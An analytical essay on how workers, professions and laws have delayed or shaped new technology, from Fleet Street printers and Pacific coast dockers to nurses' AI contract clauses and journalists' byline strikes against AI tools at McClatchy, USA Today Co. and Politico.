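It is hard to say how many workers refused the smallpox vaccine on their union's advice. One of the main objections was that workers injured by the vaccine had no assured compensation, and Michigan, Arizona and New York City's health department would not start vaccinating without it. Congress then created a no-fault compensation scheme in the Smallpox Emergency Personnel Protection Act of 2003, which *Smallpox more fear of vaccine than of attack* describes. Vaccinations almost stopped after that, which suggests that compensation was not the main obstacle.

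By then there were other reasons to refuse. There had been reports of heart problems after vaccination, and Relias Media's *IOM* links the drop in vaccinations to them. There had also been no attack. A review published by the National Academies found that the government never made clear why vaccination was urgent or fully explained the numbers it wanted. The unions may have won the compensation scheme and slowed the first few weeks, but the programme would probably have fallen far short even without their pressure.

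Electronic badges that track hospital staff also depend on each person's cooperation, since a hospital cannot locate a nurse whose badge is in her locker. Some nurses have refused to wear them, fearing that managers would use the records to discipline them. One missing badge barely affects a measure of average walking times, but it matters more when software uses the badges to send the nearest nurse to an emergency, because the software cannot locate a nurse without one, even if she is next door. But a hospital can build the tracker into the card that opens its doors. A nurse who objects alone then risks her job, and a lasting limit on tracking usually has to come from a contract.

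### When a rule makes someone necessary

A system may run without a certain professional until a court or legislature requires one. California had been executing prisoners by lethal injection without an anaesthetist. In February 2006 a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, was considering whether the state's three-drug method could leave a prisoner, Michael Morales, conscious and in pain. He said the state could either use only a barbiturate or have a qualified expert make sure Morales was unconscious. The state chose the second and found two anaesthetists who agreed to attend.

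Both withdrew hours before the execution, scheduled for just after midnight on 21 February. They had learned that they might have to step in if Morales woke up, and they considered this unethical. The state then planned to use a barbiturate alone that evening. Fogel required a licensed medical professional to inject it, and the state could not find one before the death warrant expired at midnight.

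Two people were enough because the state had no time to replace them. If one anaesthetist was enough to satisfy the order, the formula gives 2 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 2, so both had to withdraw. They did not have to persuade the thousands of other anaesthetists in California. But their last-minute decision relied on a much older organised refusal. Medical associations had long told doctors not to take part in executions, which made substitutes scarce.

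The two anaesthetists' withdrawal stopped one execution and gave the court time to examine the method. California has not executed anyone since January 2006, but later decisions also contributed to that delay. In December 2006 Fogel ruled that the state's procedure, as then carried out, was unconstitutional. Years of litigation over new procedures followed, and Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium in 2019.

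In 2006 a federal judge in Missouri also ordered the state to use an anaesthetist in executions. The state wrote to nearly 300 of them, and none agreed. An appeals court overturned the requirement in 2007, so the state no longer needed the anaesthetists, who were as unwilling as before. Missouri carried out its next execution in 2009.

Several recent laws give licensed people a similar position with AI. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and some other support. The maker of Ash, a therapy chatbot, stopped offering it in Illinois, but residents can still discuss their problems with general chatbots not sold as therapy.

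Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed physician or other qualified health professional make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, so they cannot leave it to software. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually.

Professional bodies lobbied for all three laws. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for the ban on AI therapy, the California Medical Association sponsored its state's law, and the Arizona Medical Association supported Arizona's. Their lobbying is good evidence that the professions helped, but weaker evidence that the laws would have failed without them. Legislators had also heard about chatbots that posed as therapists and patients whose insurers refused to pay for treatment, and both were popular causes. The professions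 also had an interest in keeping paid work for their members, though that doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

None of these laws required anyone to refuse a tool at work. A therapist in Illinois who likes AI can still benefit from the ban. The laws also give a single professional little power to block a tool, because an insurer that needs a doctor's signature can hire a doctor who is willing to sign. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through an automated system. Refusal would stop such a system only if nearly every qualified doctor took part, or if the law required a real review and regulators enforced it.

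### Wikipedia's volunteers

In early June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles. It planned to offer them to a tenth of mobile readers and label them as unverified. Volunteer editors objected on a public discussion page, many strongly, and one wrote "Yuck". They feared that mistakes in the summaries would damage the reputation for reliability that editors had spent two decades building. The foundation paused the trial within days and said it would involve editors in any further work on the summaries.

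The foundation could technically have gone ahead without the volunteer editors, because a language model wrote the summaries and the foundation controls the website. But it needs them for nearly everything else. They write the articles, remove vandalism and settle disputes without pay, and the foundation could not afford to hire replacements. They can also take their work elsewhere, since Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the text. Many Spanish-speaking editors did this in 2002, starting a rival encyclopedia because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. The Spanish Wikipedia took a long time to recover.

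Only a small fraction of Wikipedia's tens of thousands of active editors joined the discussion in 2025, and the foundation gave way before anyone had organised a strike. The site would have kept running even if all the editors in the discussion had stopped editing. They succeeded because they seemed to speak for many others, and because the foundation could easily give up the trial. A feature it considered essential would have been harder to stop.

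The pause kept AI summaries off Wikipedia, but search engines and chatbots went on summarising its articles. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human visits to its pages had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, and partly blamed AI answers that give people the information without a visit. Google can show such answers without the cooperation of Wikipedia's editors, as long as it can use what they have already written.

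## Bargaining over machines: printers, dockers and nurses

The doctors at Cedars-Sinai got a computer system suspended by voting against it at one meeting, but no written agreement stopped the hospital from trying again. A union can make an objection last by writing it into a contract. Members authorise a strike, and their negotiators offer to avoid or end it in return for a clause about the machine. The clause then covers everyone the union represents, including people who like the machine, until the contract expires. If the employer breaks it, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that may end with an arbitrator's ruling.

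Some clauses leave the decision entirely with the employer. In Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the university reserves the right to use AI "in its sole discretion" and offers its union a committee where it can raise concerns. A notice clause requires the employer to disclose its plans first. 1199SEIU's *Kaleida Health Master Negotiations 2025 Proposal* (2025), which a health workers' union put to a hospital system in Buffalo, New York, asked for notice of any major technological change affecting staff and for access to managers who understood it. Notice gives a union time to organise, but the employer can still go ahead. Under a consent clause, the employer needs the union's agreement. A job guarantee allows the employer to introduce the technology but not to dismiss people because of it. A ban prohibits the technology for the life of the contract.

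A union that can keep a machine out can also charge for letting it in. Suppose the machine would save the employer G a year and cost the union's members L a year in lost pay. The members will want at least L and the employer will pay at most G, so they can make a deal only if

G > L

If a machine saves an employer $1 million a year and costs union members $2 million, the union keeps it out. Once a better version saves $3 million, any yearly payment to members between $2 million and $3 million leaves both sides better off. A consent clause should therefore delay a machine only until its savings can cover the members' losses. This assumes that members will accept money for the loss of their trade, and that the employer can't get the work done without them.

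### New York's printers

Until the 1970s most large newspapers set type in hot metal. An operator typed a story at a Linotype machine, which cast each line as a bar of lead alloy. From 1951 news agencies sent out punched tape that could drive these machines, so nobody at the newspaper had to retype the story. In New York the printers' union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, kept the agencies' tape out. It also enforced a practice called "bogus", in which printers set again an advertisement that had arrived ready to print, then threw the new version away.

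In late 1962 the Los Angeles Times, which had kept the printers' union out, began using a computer to divide text into lines and hyphenate words. That December New York's printers began a 114-day strike, partly over automation. The settlement let publishers use tape for stock-market tables, provided no printer lost a job because of it. A 1965 contract then gave the union a veto over further automation.

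In 1974 the union gave up its veto in an eleven-year contract that let The New York Times and the Daily News automate their composing rooms in return for guaranteeing their printers jobs for life. The New York Times produced its last hot-metal edition in July 1978, about fifteen and a half years after the Los Angeles Times first used its computer.

The printers caused only part of that gap. The computers of 1962 only prepared tape for machines that still cast metal. Photographic typesetters and editing terminals good enough to replace a big daily's composing room arrived around 1970, and most American dailies gave up hot metal over the following decade. Nor did the printers cause the four years after the 1974 agreement, when the union had already consented and the paper was still converting. If The New York Times could otherwise have started converting in 1970, the veto delayed the full system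 by about four years. It delayed the simpler uses of tape and computers for longer, probably more than ten years.

New York's printers gave in partly because the machines had improved, which fits the condition above. But their bargaining position was also getting worse. Four of the city's seven big dailies had closed or merged with other papers by 1967. Managers and clerks could set type themselves on the new equipment, so a strike in 1980 might not have stopped a paper. The union's leader, Bertram Powers, traded away the veto while the union could still get something in return.

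The lifetime guarantee protected existing printers but did nothing for young people who might have become printers. As the old printers retired, the International Typographical Union shrank, and in 1987 it merged into a union of communications workers.

### Fleet Street

London's national newspapers, most of them in or near Fleet Street, took longer to adopt computer typesetting. The compositors' union, the National Graphical Association, insisted that only its members could use a keyboard that set type. A journalist using a computer system could type a story once and send it straight to the typesetting machine, which made much of the compositors' work unnecessary.

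In 1976 publishers and national union leaders drew up a plan to bring in the new systems without compulsory redundancies. It resembled the New York deal, but the print unions' members voted it down. The owners of The Times and The Sunday Times then tried to force the change by closing both papers at the end of November 1978. The papers reopened almost a year later, having lost about £40 million, and the compositors still controlled the keyboards. The Times switched to computer typesetting in 1982, but union operators retyped everything the journalists wrote.

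The Nottingham Evening Post had journalists typing directly into its system in 1976, ten years before The Times did. That gap probably overstates the delay, because few other provincial papers followed Nottingham until about 1985. But the provincial papers dealt with the same union, so they can't show what would have happened without it. American dailies are a better comparison. Many had reporters writing on terminals by the late 1970s, which suggests that Fleet Street was seven or eight years late. Some of that delay may have had financial causes, since many American papers had no local competitor, while London's competed fiercely and often lost money.

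Resistance in Fleet Street ended when an employer found other people to do the work. Rupert Murdoch's company secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London. When about 5,500 of its staff went on strike in January 1986, it dismissed them and moved its four national papers, including The Times, to Wapping overnight. Members of the electricians' union ran the plant, and most of the journalists agreed to work there. The company distributed the papers by lorry because railway workers might have refused to carry them.

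The compositors had been strong because almost no one was willing to replace them (s in the previous section's formula was close to zero). Wapping raised s within days. New laws had also restricted sympathy strikes, and when one print union tried to block distribution, a court seized its funds. In mid-1986 the strikers rejected about £50 million in compensation, and in February 1987 they gave up. Other national papers soon adopted similar systems, and within a few years most of them had left Fleet Street.

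The compositors kept their work for several years longer than they might have under the 1976 plan, although that plan would also have protected their jobs. Neither city's printers seem to have slowed the development of the equipment, because its makers had plenty of customers elsewhere.

### The Pacific coast dockers

Fourteen years before Powers's bargain, dockers on America's Pacific coast made a similar one, having delayed the technology much less. Before containers, gangs of men carried loose cargo on and off ships. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had won minimum gang sizes and limits on the weight of each load, and sometimes had men handle the same cargo twice.

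In October 1960 the union agreed to give up most of these rules. The shipping companies promised not to lay off fully registered dockers because of mechanisation, and agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from an earlier deal, the fund came to

5 × 5.5 + 1.5 = $29 million

The money paid for early retirement and for a guaranteed minimum income if work ran short. By most estimates the companies saved several times that amount. Trade grew so fast that the guarantee never paid out, and the union later divided the unused money among its members.

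Containers began sailing from San Francisco Bay in 1958, only two years before the agreement. Much of the agreement's early effect was on loose cargo, which smaller gangs could now handle with forklifts and heavier loads. It almost certainly allowed faster mechanisation than the old rules would have, but it left out the men who had not yet gained full registration. Payment did not settle every dispute. In 1971 the dockers went on strike for more than four months in all, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

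London's dockers had no such bargain. From early 1968 their union refused for about two years to let most container ships use the new terminal at Tilbury, on the Thames. Some of the traffic went to ports on the Continent, and some went to Felixstowe, a small English port outside the national scheme that governed dock labour. The refusal delayed container traffic at Tilbury, but shippers could still use containers through other ports, and Felixstowe grew into Britain's largest container port.

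### Automated ports

The current dispute is about cranes and vehicles that run without an operator. A terminal in Rotterdam led the change, introducing driverless vehicles and automatic stacking cranes in 1993. The first American terminal with automatic stacking cranes opened in Virginia in 2007, 14 years after Rotterdam. The first on the Pacific coast began automated operations in Los Angeles in 2014, 21 years after Rotterdam.

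The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockers from Maine to Texas, won a ban on fully automated terminals in 2018. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it ratified a new contract in February 2025 that keeps the ban until September 2030. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, such as stacking cranes that a person controls for part of each move, but they must protect union jobs and create new positions when they add such cranes. The contract also raises dockers' pay by about 62 percent over six years.

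A comparison between the two coasts suggests that the ban on full automation explains only part of the lag. In 2008 the Pacific coast union accepted the employers' right to automate. By 2024 companies had used that right at only three of the dozen or so container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, and at none in Oakland, Seattle or Tacoma. Union members kept objecting, and in 2019 their protests held up a permit for one of the three terminals for a few months. But if most operators chose not to automate where they had the right, many on the east coast would probably have made the same choice without the ban.

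Cost is the main rival explanation. Rebuilding a working terminal around the machines can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the results have often disappointed. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automation cut terminals' operating costs by 15 to 35 percent but lowered their productivity by 7 to 15 percent. Only about 4 percent of the world's container capacity was automated in 2021, according to the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. China has no independent unions to stop a port from automating, yet its first automated terminal, at Xiamen, opened at about the same time as the one in Los Angeles. However, China's dockers cost less to employ, so its ports had less to gain from automating.

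Rotterdam's dockers had a strong union too, which makes it harder to blame unions in general. The east coast ban has probably delayed full automation at a small number of terminals and made no difference at the rest. The delay at those few could last longer than the contract, because a terminal takes years to plan and rebuild, and an operator can't safely order machines for 2031 without knowing whether the next contract will allow them.

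### What New York's nurses won

American nurses have begun bargaining over AI much earlier in its use. Mills Rodrigo writes in Tech Policy Press that National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, was one of the first American unions to speak out about AI and is more critical of it than the others. The union would rather hospitals dealt with understaffing by hiring more nurses than by buying technology.

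The New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) led about 15,000 nurses on strike on 12 January 2026. NYSNA's *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) calls it the largest nurses' strike in the city's history. Staffing, health benefits and pay mattered at least as much as AI in the dispute. On 11 February about 10,500 nurses at the Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals ratified three-year contracts with raises of more than 12 percent and protections against AI, according to Fortune (2026). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar offer and stayed on strike until 21 February.

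NYSNA quoted one of its leaders as saying the contracts had created "safeguards against artificial intelligence for the first time." The clause at NewYork-Presbyterian, quoted in Schreiber (2026), *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, is modest. A nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may follow her own clinical judgment. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees," management and the union "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts." Schreiber writes for the World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the union's leaders, but the quoted words support his complaint that the clause promises discussion but does not guarantee jobs.

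The first half of this clause lets a nurse at NewYork-Presbyterian reject a machine's advice on a particular patient, but it doesn't let her keep the machine off her ward. She doesn't have to work around the system in secret, as some of the British nurses did with their care plans.

The second half is weaker than the notice clause proposed in Buffalo in one respect, because the duty to meet depends on AI reducing the number of staff. By then the hospital may have signed a contract with a supplier and reorganised the work. The two sides could also dispute whether the software is AI and whether it "directly" caused the loss. The clause gives the union no right to refuse the technology, so the union has no veto for the hospital to buy out, unlike the New York printers, whose veto the publishers bought out in 1974.

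### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

The Montefiore nurses' AI clause was tested within months. *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI* (Hughes, 2026) quotes part of the clause, which is worded much like NewYork-Presbyterian's. If AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital must meet the union to "avoid those impacts."

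The dispute is about 12 nurses in utilization review. They read patients' records and argued to insurers that treatment was medically necessary, so that insurers would cover the care and pay the hospital. When the nurses returned from the strike in February, they had to start using a tool from Datavant that shortens the process of sending records to insurers. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for almost 40 years, told Prism (2026) that the nurses thought the tool was meant to help clear the backlog from the strike. When the backlog was gone, managers told them to keep using it.

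On 6 May a union representative told the nurses that the hospital planned to cut their jobs. Letters dated 28 May gave them 45 days' notice, and the jobs ended on 12 July. In the letters, management said it would look for suitable alternative posts but did not guarantee any, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026).

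The nurses' union, NYSNA, says that AI replaced the nurses and that the hospital, Montefiore, broke the contract. In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), Shuler asked Montefiore to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review and use AI to support nurses. A city council member asked the hospital to pause the 45-day clock while the two sides talked.

Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and denied that Datavant had replaced the nurses. A spokesperson told the Bronx Times that the technology was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process" (*Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, 2026). One of the nurses, Ajita Mathew, said management had told them that Datavant was not actually AI and that someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer. Management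 did not make clear whether a nurse or a machine would do this.

Prism noted that Datavant's website describes the company as an AI platform, but such a company can also sell ordinary software. The hospital has not publicly explained who or what now does the nurses' work. The public evidence shows that the hospital introduced a new tool and then eliminated the jobs of the people using it, but not how much of their work AI took over.

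The union has filed a grievance, arguing that Montefiore failed to meet with it over the changes. Hughes reported in December 2026 that the hospital's executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. No ruling had been reported by then. An arbitrator who sided with the union might order a meeting or restore the jobs, but the wording Hughes quotes requires only a meeting. Even a clear win can be slow to take effect. Schreiber reported that NewYork-Presbyterian appealed an award of about $400,000 for understaffing and would not pay while the appeal was pending.

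So far the clause has not visibly delayed anything at Montefiore. The tool was in use soon after the strike, and the layoffs took effect on the date in the letters. The clause may have made the change harder for the hospital by giving the union a legal claim and politicians a broken promise to point to. Whether that has made other hospitals more cautious is unknown.

The nurses also had less bargaining power than the compositors or the Canadian emergency doctors, because a hospital can stay open for some time without utilization review, though late payments would eventually hurt it. The nurses probably had the most influence just after the strike, when the hospital needed them to clear the backlog, but they did not yet know that their jobs were at risk. Most American union contracts forbid strikes while they are in force, so the nurses might have lost their jobs sooner if they had refused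 the tool together. With a notice clause, they could at least have asked in February what the tool was for.

### Allegheny General

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won AI protections without striking. About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there belong to SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania. On 15 October 2026, 99 percent of those voting authorised a strike, and on 26 October they ratified a contract that runs until 13 October 2029. According to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026), the contract contains the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment.

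The strike vote was mainly about staffing, and the contract also includes $35 million for wages and an average raise of nearly 16 percent. It is hard to tell how much the nurses gave up elsewhere to get the AI terms, or whether the hospital had wanted to do anything those terms forbid. The hospital's owner welcomed the contract without mentioning AI.

Protecting a staffing ratio could still affect AI more than a promise to meet would. A ratio limits how many patients each nurse may have, and if it holds whatever software the hospital buys, the hospital can't use a monitoring tool to justify giving a nurse six patients instead of four. That lowers G, the money the tool can save, so tools that pay for themselves mainly by cutting nursing staff become less attractive, while tools that save time or catch mistakes remain as attractive as before. The ratio would influence what the hospital buys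 without anyone having to prove that a product is AI.

The protection depends on the exact wording, and a ratio covers only staff whose numbers depend on how many patients there are. The utilization review nurses at Montefiore had no patients of their own, so a ratio would probably not have saved them. Nor would it have helped the technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms on monitors at Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* that the hospital is replacing dozens of them with technology that sends the data directly to caregivers. Their union was meeting managers in November 2026 to "determine next steps" for the people affected. The hospital had already announced its decision, so the union was left to bargain mostly over how the technicians would leave.

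### Knowing which tools are in the building

A union can't invoke a clause about AI unless it knows that the employer is using AI. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) list AI tools that a nurse may encounter in a typical day. They started with tools that nurses named in focus groups, added others from industry and news sources, and revised the list after feedback at workshops. They also studied three products closely: Timpani, which schedules shifts; Oxevision, which monitors patients; and Epic's charting software. The fictional nurse in their introduction, whose day combines real nurses' experiences, deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one shift.

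Wells and Park argue that hospitals are bringing AI into nursing quickly, haphazardly and "seemingly" covertly. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, campaigns for tighter control of the industry and describes its own health research as "action-oriented." Focus groups are useful for listing the tools in use, since a nurse can reveal one that no hospital has announced, but they can't show how common each tool is or how typical the complaints are. A composite shift with eight kinds of AI may include more AI than almost any real shift. A list of tools also doesn't show that nurses have refused or delayed any of them.

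Wells and Park's inventory counted systems that learn patterns from data. It left out older scoring systems in which experts had fixed the points in advance, such as the Braden scale, which estimates a patient's risk of bedsores. If a contract used the same test, Montefiore's nurses could tell whether it covered Datavant's software only if they knew how the software worked inside, which the hospital says even its executives don't know exactly. The Buffalo proposal mostly avoids this problem because it covers any major technological change that affects staff.

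### Delay, terms or payment

The printers could delay computer typesetting because they could stop a newspaper, and employers paid them to end the delay because the new machines saved so much. The Pacific coast dockers sold their work rules early and probably sped up mechanisation. In both cases employers bought out workers who had a recognised power to refuse. No hospital contract described above gives nurses that power over AI, so it isn't surprising that none includes a fund or a job for life.

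The nurses' contracts mainly change the terms on which hospitals use AI, which is also closer to what many nurses want than refusing it. According to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), Shuler said that she and her colleagues were not against technology but objected to new technology without evidence. Kaiser Permanente's agreement with its unions, which brings workers into decisions about AI, has a similar aim. A tool that nurses helped choose might even spread faster than one imposed on them.

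Nobody appears to have compared when hospitals with and without these clauses started using the same tool, so we don't know whether any of the clauses delays adoption. Unions may have won the strongest clauses at hospitals that never intended to cut nursing jobs. The contracts are also short, and Allegheny General's nurses will next bargain over AI in 2029. If by then the hospital has installed tools that do part of their work, it will be able to withstand a strike more easily than it could have in 2026.

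## Journalists' byline strikes and disputes over AI

Journalists have bargained over AI much as nurses have, but they can also withhold their names. In a byline strike, they keep working but jointly refuse to let the publisher print their names on their stories. The publisher still gets the work but loses whatever trust readers place in the writer's name.

When the dispute is about an AI tool, journalists usually withhold their names only from stories that the tool writes or appears beside. Suppose an AI version of a story costs c to produce, mostly in an editor's time, and earns V with a reporter's name on it and v without. Withholding the name makes the version unprofitable only if

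v < c < V

If an AI summary takes $7 worth of an editor's time and earns $12 with a byline and $9 without one, withholding the byline costs the publisher $3. The publisher will keep running the summary because it still earns $2 more than it costs. AI summaries are cheap to make, so withholding bylines will stop them only if the byline accounts for a large part of their value.

Byline strikes are older than AI, and most have been about pay or editorial control. Reporters at The Washington Post withheld their names during contract talks in 2002. Reporters at the Montreal Gazette did the same in December 2001 because its owner, CanWest, had begun requiring its papers to print chain-wide editorials. CanWest kept issuing the editorials, and managers warned staff against criticising the company in public. There is little evidence that earlier byline strikes alone changed a publisher's decision.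 They often accompany other pressure, such as the threat of a full strike, and many readers probably never notice a missing name.

Journalists also keep their pay during a byline strike. Some union contracts give reporters a right to remove their bylines, so they can withhold them even while the contract forbids them to stop work.

### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy owns about 30 American newspapers, including the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee. In early 2026 it began giving its newsrooms a "content scaling agent" built on Anthropic's Claude. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes how an editor imports links to one or more published stories and picks up to five target audiences. The software then writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words, such as a bulleted summary or an explainer full of phrases chosen to do well on Google. One Miami Herald story about a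 supermarket's weighing scales shrank from nearly 1,100 words to 212, including the AI disclaimer.

At a company meeting on 17 March, Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said the company would put reporters' names on these versions unless a contract let them refuse, and would still rewrite the work of those who did. "We're going to do it anyway," she said, "but they're not going to get credit for it." Another executive, Eric Nelson, wanted the names because they showed "authority" to Google.

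Ten days later, 31 of the 35 members of the Sacramento Bee's union wrote to management, invoking a contract provision that lets reporters withhold their bylines in protest. TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI* reports that on 1 April the executive editor confirmed that the paper would not put reporters' names on the tool's stories. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and the union's vice chair, welcomed this but said it did not settle the staff's larger concerns about AI.

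The labels on AI stories at three McClatchy papers that spring show what the contracts changed:

- The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had no union. It credited "reporting by" the original reporter and added that the story was "produced with AI assistance".
- The Miami Herald's contract gives reporters some control over their bylines. Its label was "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter.
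- The Sacramento Bee named an editor, or credited the staff as a whole, and disclosed the use of AI.

All three papers had the same owner and the same tool, so their contracts very probably explain the different labels. But all three still published the AI stories, and the refusal at the Bee didn't keep the tool out of other newsrooms. The Idaho Statesman was not using it in early April, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reported on 30 April that the paper had recently introduced it.

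Mills Rodrigo (2026) wrote in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that reporters elsewhere in the chain made the same demand as those at the Bee, and that management in many newsrooms agreed and used editors' names instead. But Vetter said that reporters in Wichita and Raleigh had chosen to sign AI-drafted stories because they had substantially reworked them. Statesman reporters worried that without their names on the AI stories they would fall behind in page views, which their managers track.

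The protest did help journalists organise. In late April staff at the Centre Daily Times read that colleagues at other papers were withholding their bylines. Within two weeks all seven of its journalists had signed union cards, according to *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* by The NewsGuild, the union that represents most of the journalists in these disputes. By August the seven had an agreement that let them withhold bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty. In July journalists at McClatchy's papers in Washington State and Idaho had ratified a contract that bars the company from replacing staff with AI.

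Several unions also filed grievances because their contracts required notice, normally 30 days, before the company introduced new technology. At the Bee, the union learned of the tool only after editors had asked reporters to work with it. Proper notice would have delayed the tool by about a month in those newsrooms, and probably longer if the unions had used the time to bargain. A ruling in the unions' favour now would come long after the tool was in use.

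In September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications. The Miami Herald lost 20 union members and five managers, about a quarter of its newsroom, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future*. At the Statesman, ten of 22 union members lost their jobs, including Bryan Clark, who had helped negotiate the Idaho contract's limits on AI.

It is unclear how much AI had to do with the layoffs. A person close to McClatchy's executives told The New York Times that the cuts were about business performance, not AI. The company told the Idaho union that inability to pay wages was not the reason for the cuts. Lange noted that the Bee's contract says only that AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs, the same word that weakens the nurses' clause at NewYork-Presbyterian. There is no evidence that McClatchy chose people because they had withheld their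 bylines, but the layoffs removed many of the people who could do so, and nearly half the union's members at the Statesman.

McClatchy has since expanded its plans for AI. For *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, Keierleber (2026) obtained a recording of a 6 November staff meeting at which executives said that local journalism was no longer a viable business model. They presented four new websites, about crime, the outdoors, college sports and the coastal South, and a restructuring that would put AI agents into daily work across the company. The byline strikes took reporters' names off many AI stories, but there is no sign that they delayed the tool.

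### A chatbot at two Ohio papers

USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, runs the largest American newspaper chain. In June 2025 it began testing DeeperDive, a chatbot made by the advertising company Taboola, which answers readers' questions and summarises the papers' coverage. The test began with about 1 percent of USA Today's audience, and the company later added the chatbot to the websites of its local papers.

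Journalists at two of these papers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, announced on 28 October 2026 that they would withhold their names from stories featuring the chatbot for 14 days, a period that included the midterm elections of 3 November. They wanted the company to pause DeeperDive and follow its own rule that a person must check computer-generated content before publication. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) reports that in October the chatbot replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case.

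That error gives reporters a reason to remove their names, since a chatbot is less likely to accuse a reporter whose name isn't on the page. Removing bylines puts little pressure on the company, though, because DeeperDive can summarise an unsigned story as easily as a signed one. The fixed end date also let managers wait for the strike to finish. Neither side appears to have announced a pause or any other change to the chatbot since the 14 days ended.

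### Contract talks in Seattle and at Reuters

Journalists at The Seattle Times picketed their offices on 30 September 2026 during contract talks. Management had already agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026). The union wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, and said that copy editors, photographers and others were still unprotected.

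The concession covers the work that readers most associate with journalism, but the paper may never have planned to automate that work. Copy editing is probably easier to hand over to AI, because an editor can check the result against the original text. If so, the union has protected the work that was least at risk. But a written promise would prevent the paper from changing its mind during the contract. If "write" covers rewriting, the promise would also rule out AI versions of stories like McClatchy's.

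Reuters journalists have threatened to withhold their work as well as their bylines. On 16 November, nearly 96 percent of the union's almost 300 members at the news agency voted on whether to authorise a strike, and 94 percent of those voted yes. They had been working under an expired contract since December 2025. NewsGuild of New York's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026) lists three demands about AI that management had rejected: adequate human oversight of AI-generated content, compensation for people who lose their jobs to AI, and a share of the money Reuters earns by licensing journalists' work to AI companies.

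The last two demands resemble the printers' and dockers' bargains, in which workers accepted a machine in return for money. Only the demand for human oversight would restrict how Reuters uses AI. The union also says the company's pay offer would not keep up with inflation, so the vote doesn't show how many members would strike over AI alone.

A strike would be the first open-ended one at Reuters since 1980, according to a Poynter report quoted in *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages* (Culpepper, 2026). The union's last walkout, in 2022, lasted 24 hours. Reuters sells minute-by-minute news to clients including financial traders, so it could lose business within hours of a stoppage. But staff around the world who are outside this union could cover some of the work. The union's negotiators do not appear to have called a strike yet.

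### Politico's two AI products

Politico, a political news outlet, is the clearest case of journalists getting AI tools withdrawn. Its journalists' first union contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

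The dispute was about two products:

- Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage. No journalist edited it.
- Report-Builder, made with a company called Capitol AI, wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers. The reports cited journalists' work by name, but no editor reviewed them.

The union filed grievances in August 2024. On 26 November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated the contract's requirements for notice, bargaining and human oversight with both products. He found factual errors that Politico had left uncorrected in the summaries, and "glaring errors" in the reports, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work.

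The ruling left the two sides to negotiate a remedy. After several months, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced. The contract did not delay either launch, and Report-Builder was still available more than 15 months after the union complained, but the arbitration ended its use. McClatchy's and Ohio's journalists have not achieved this with their tools.

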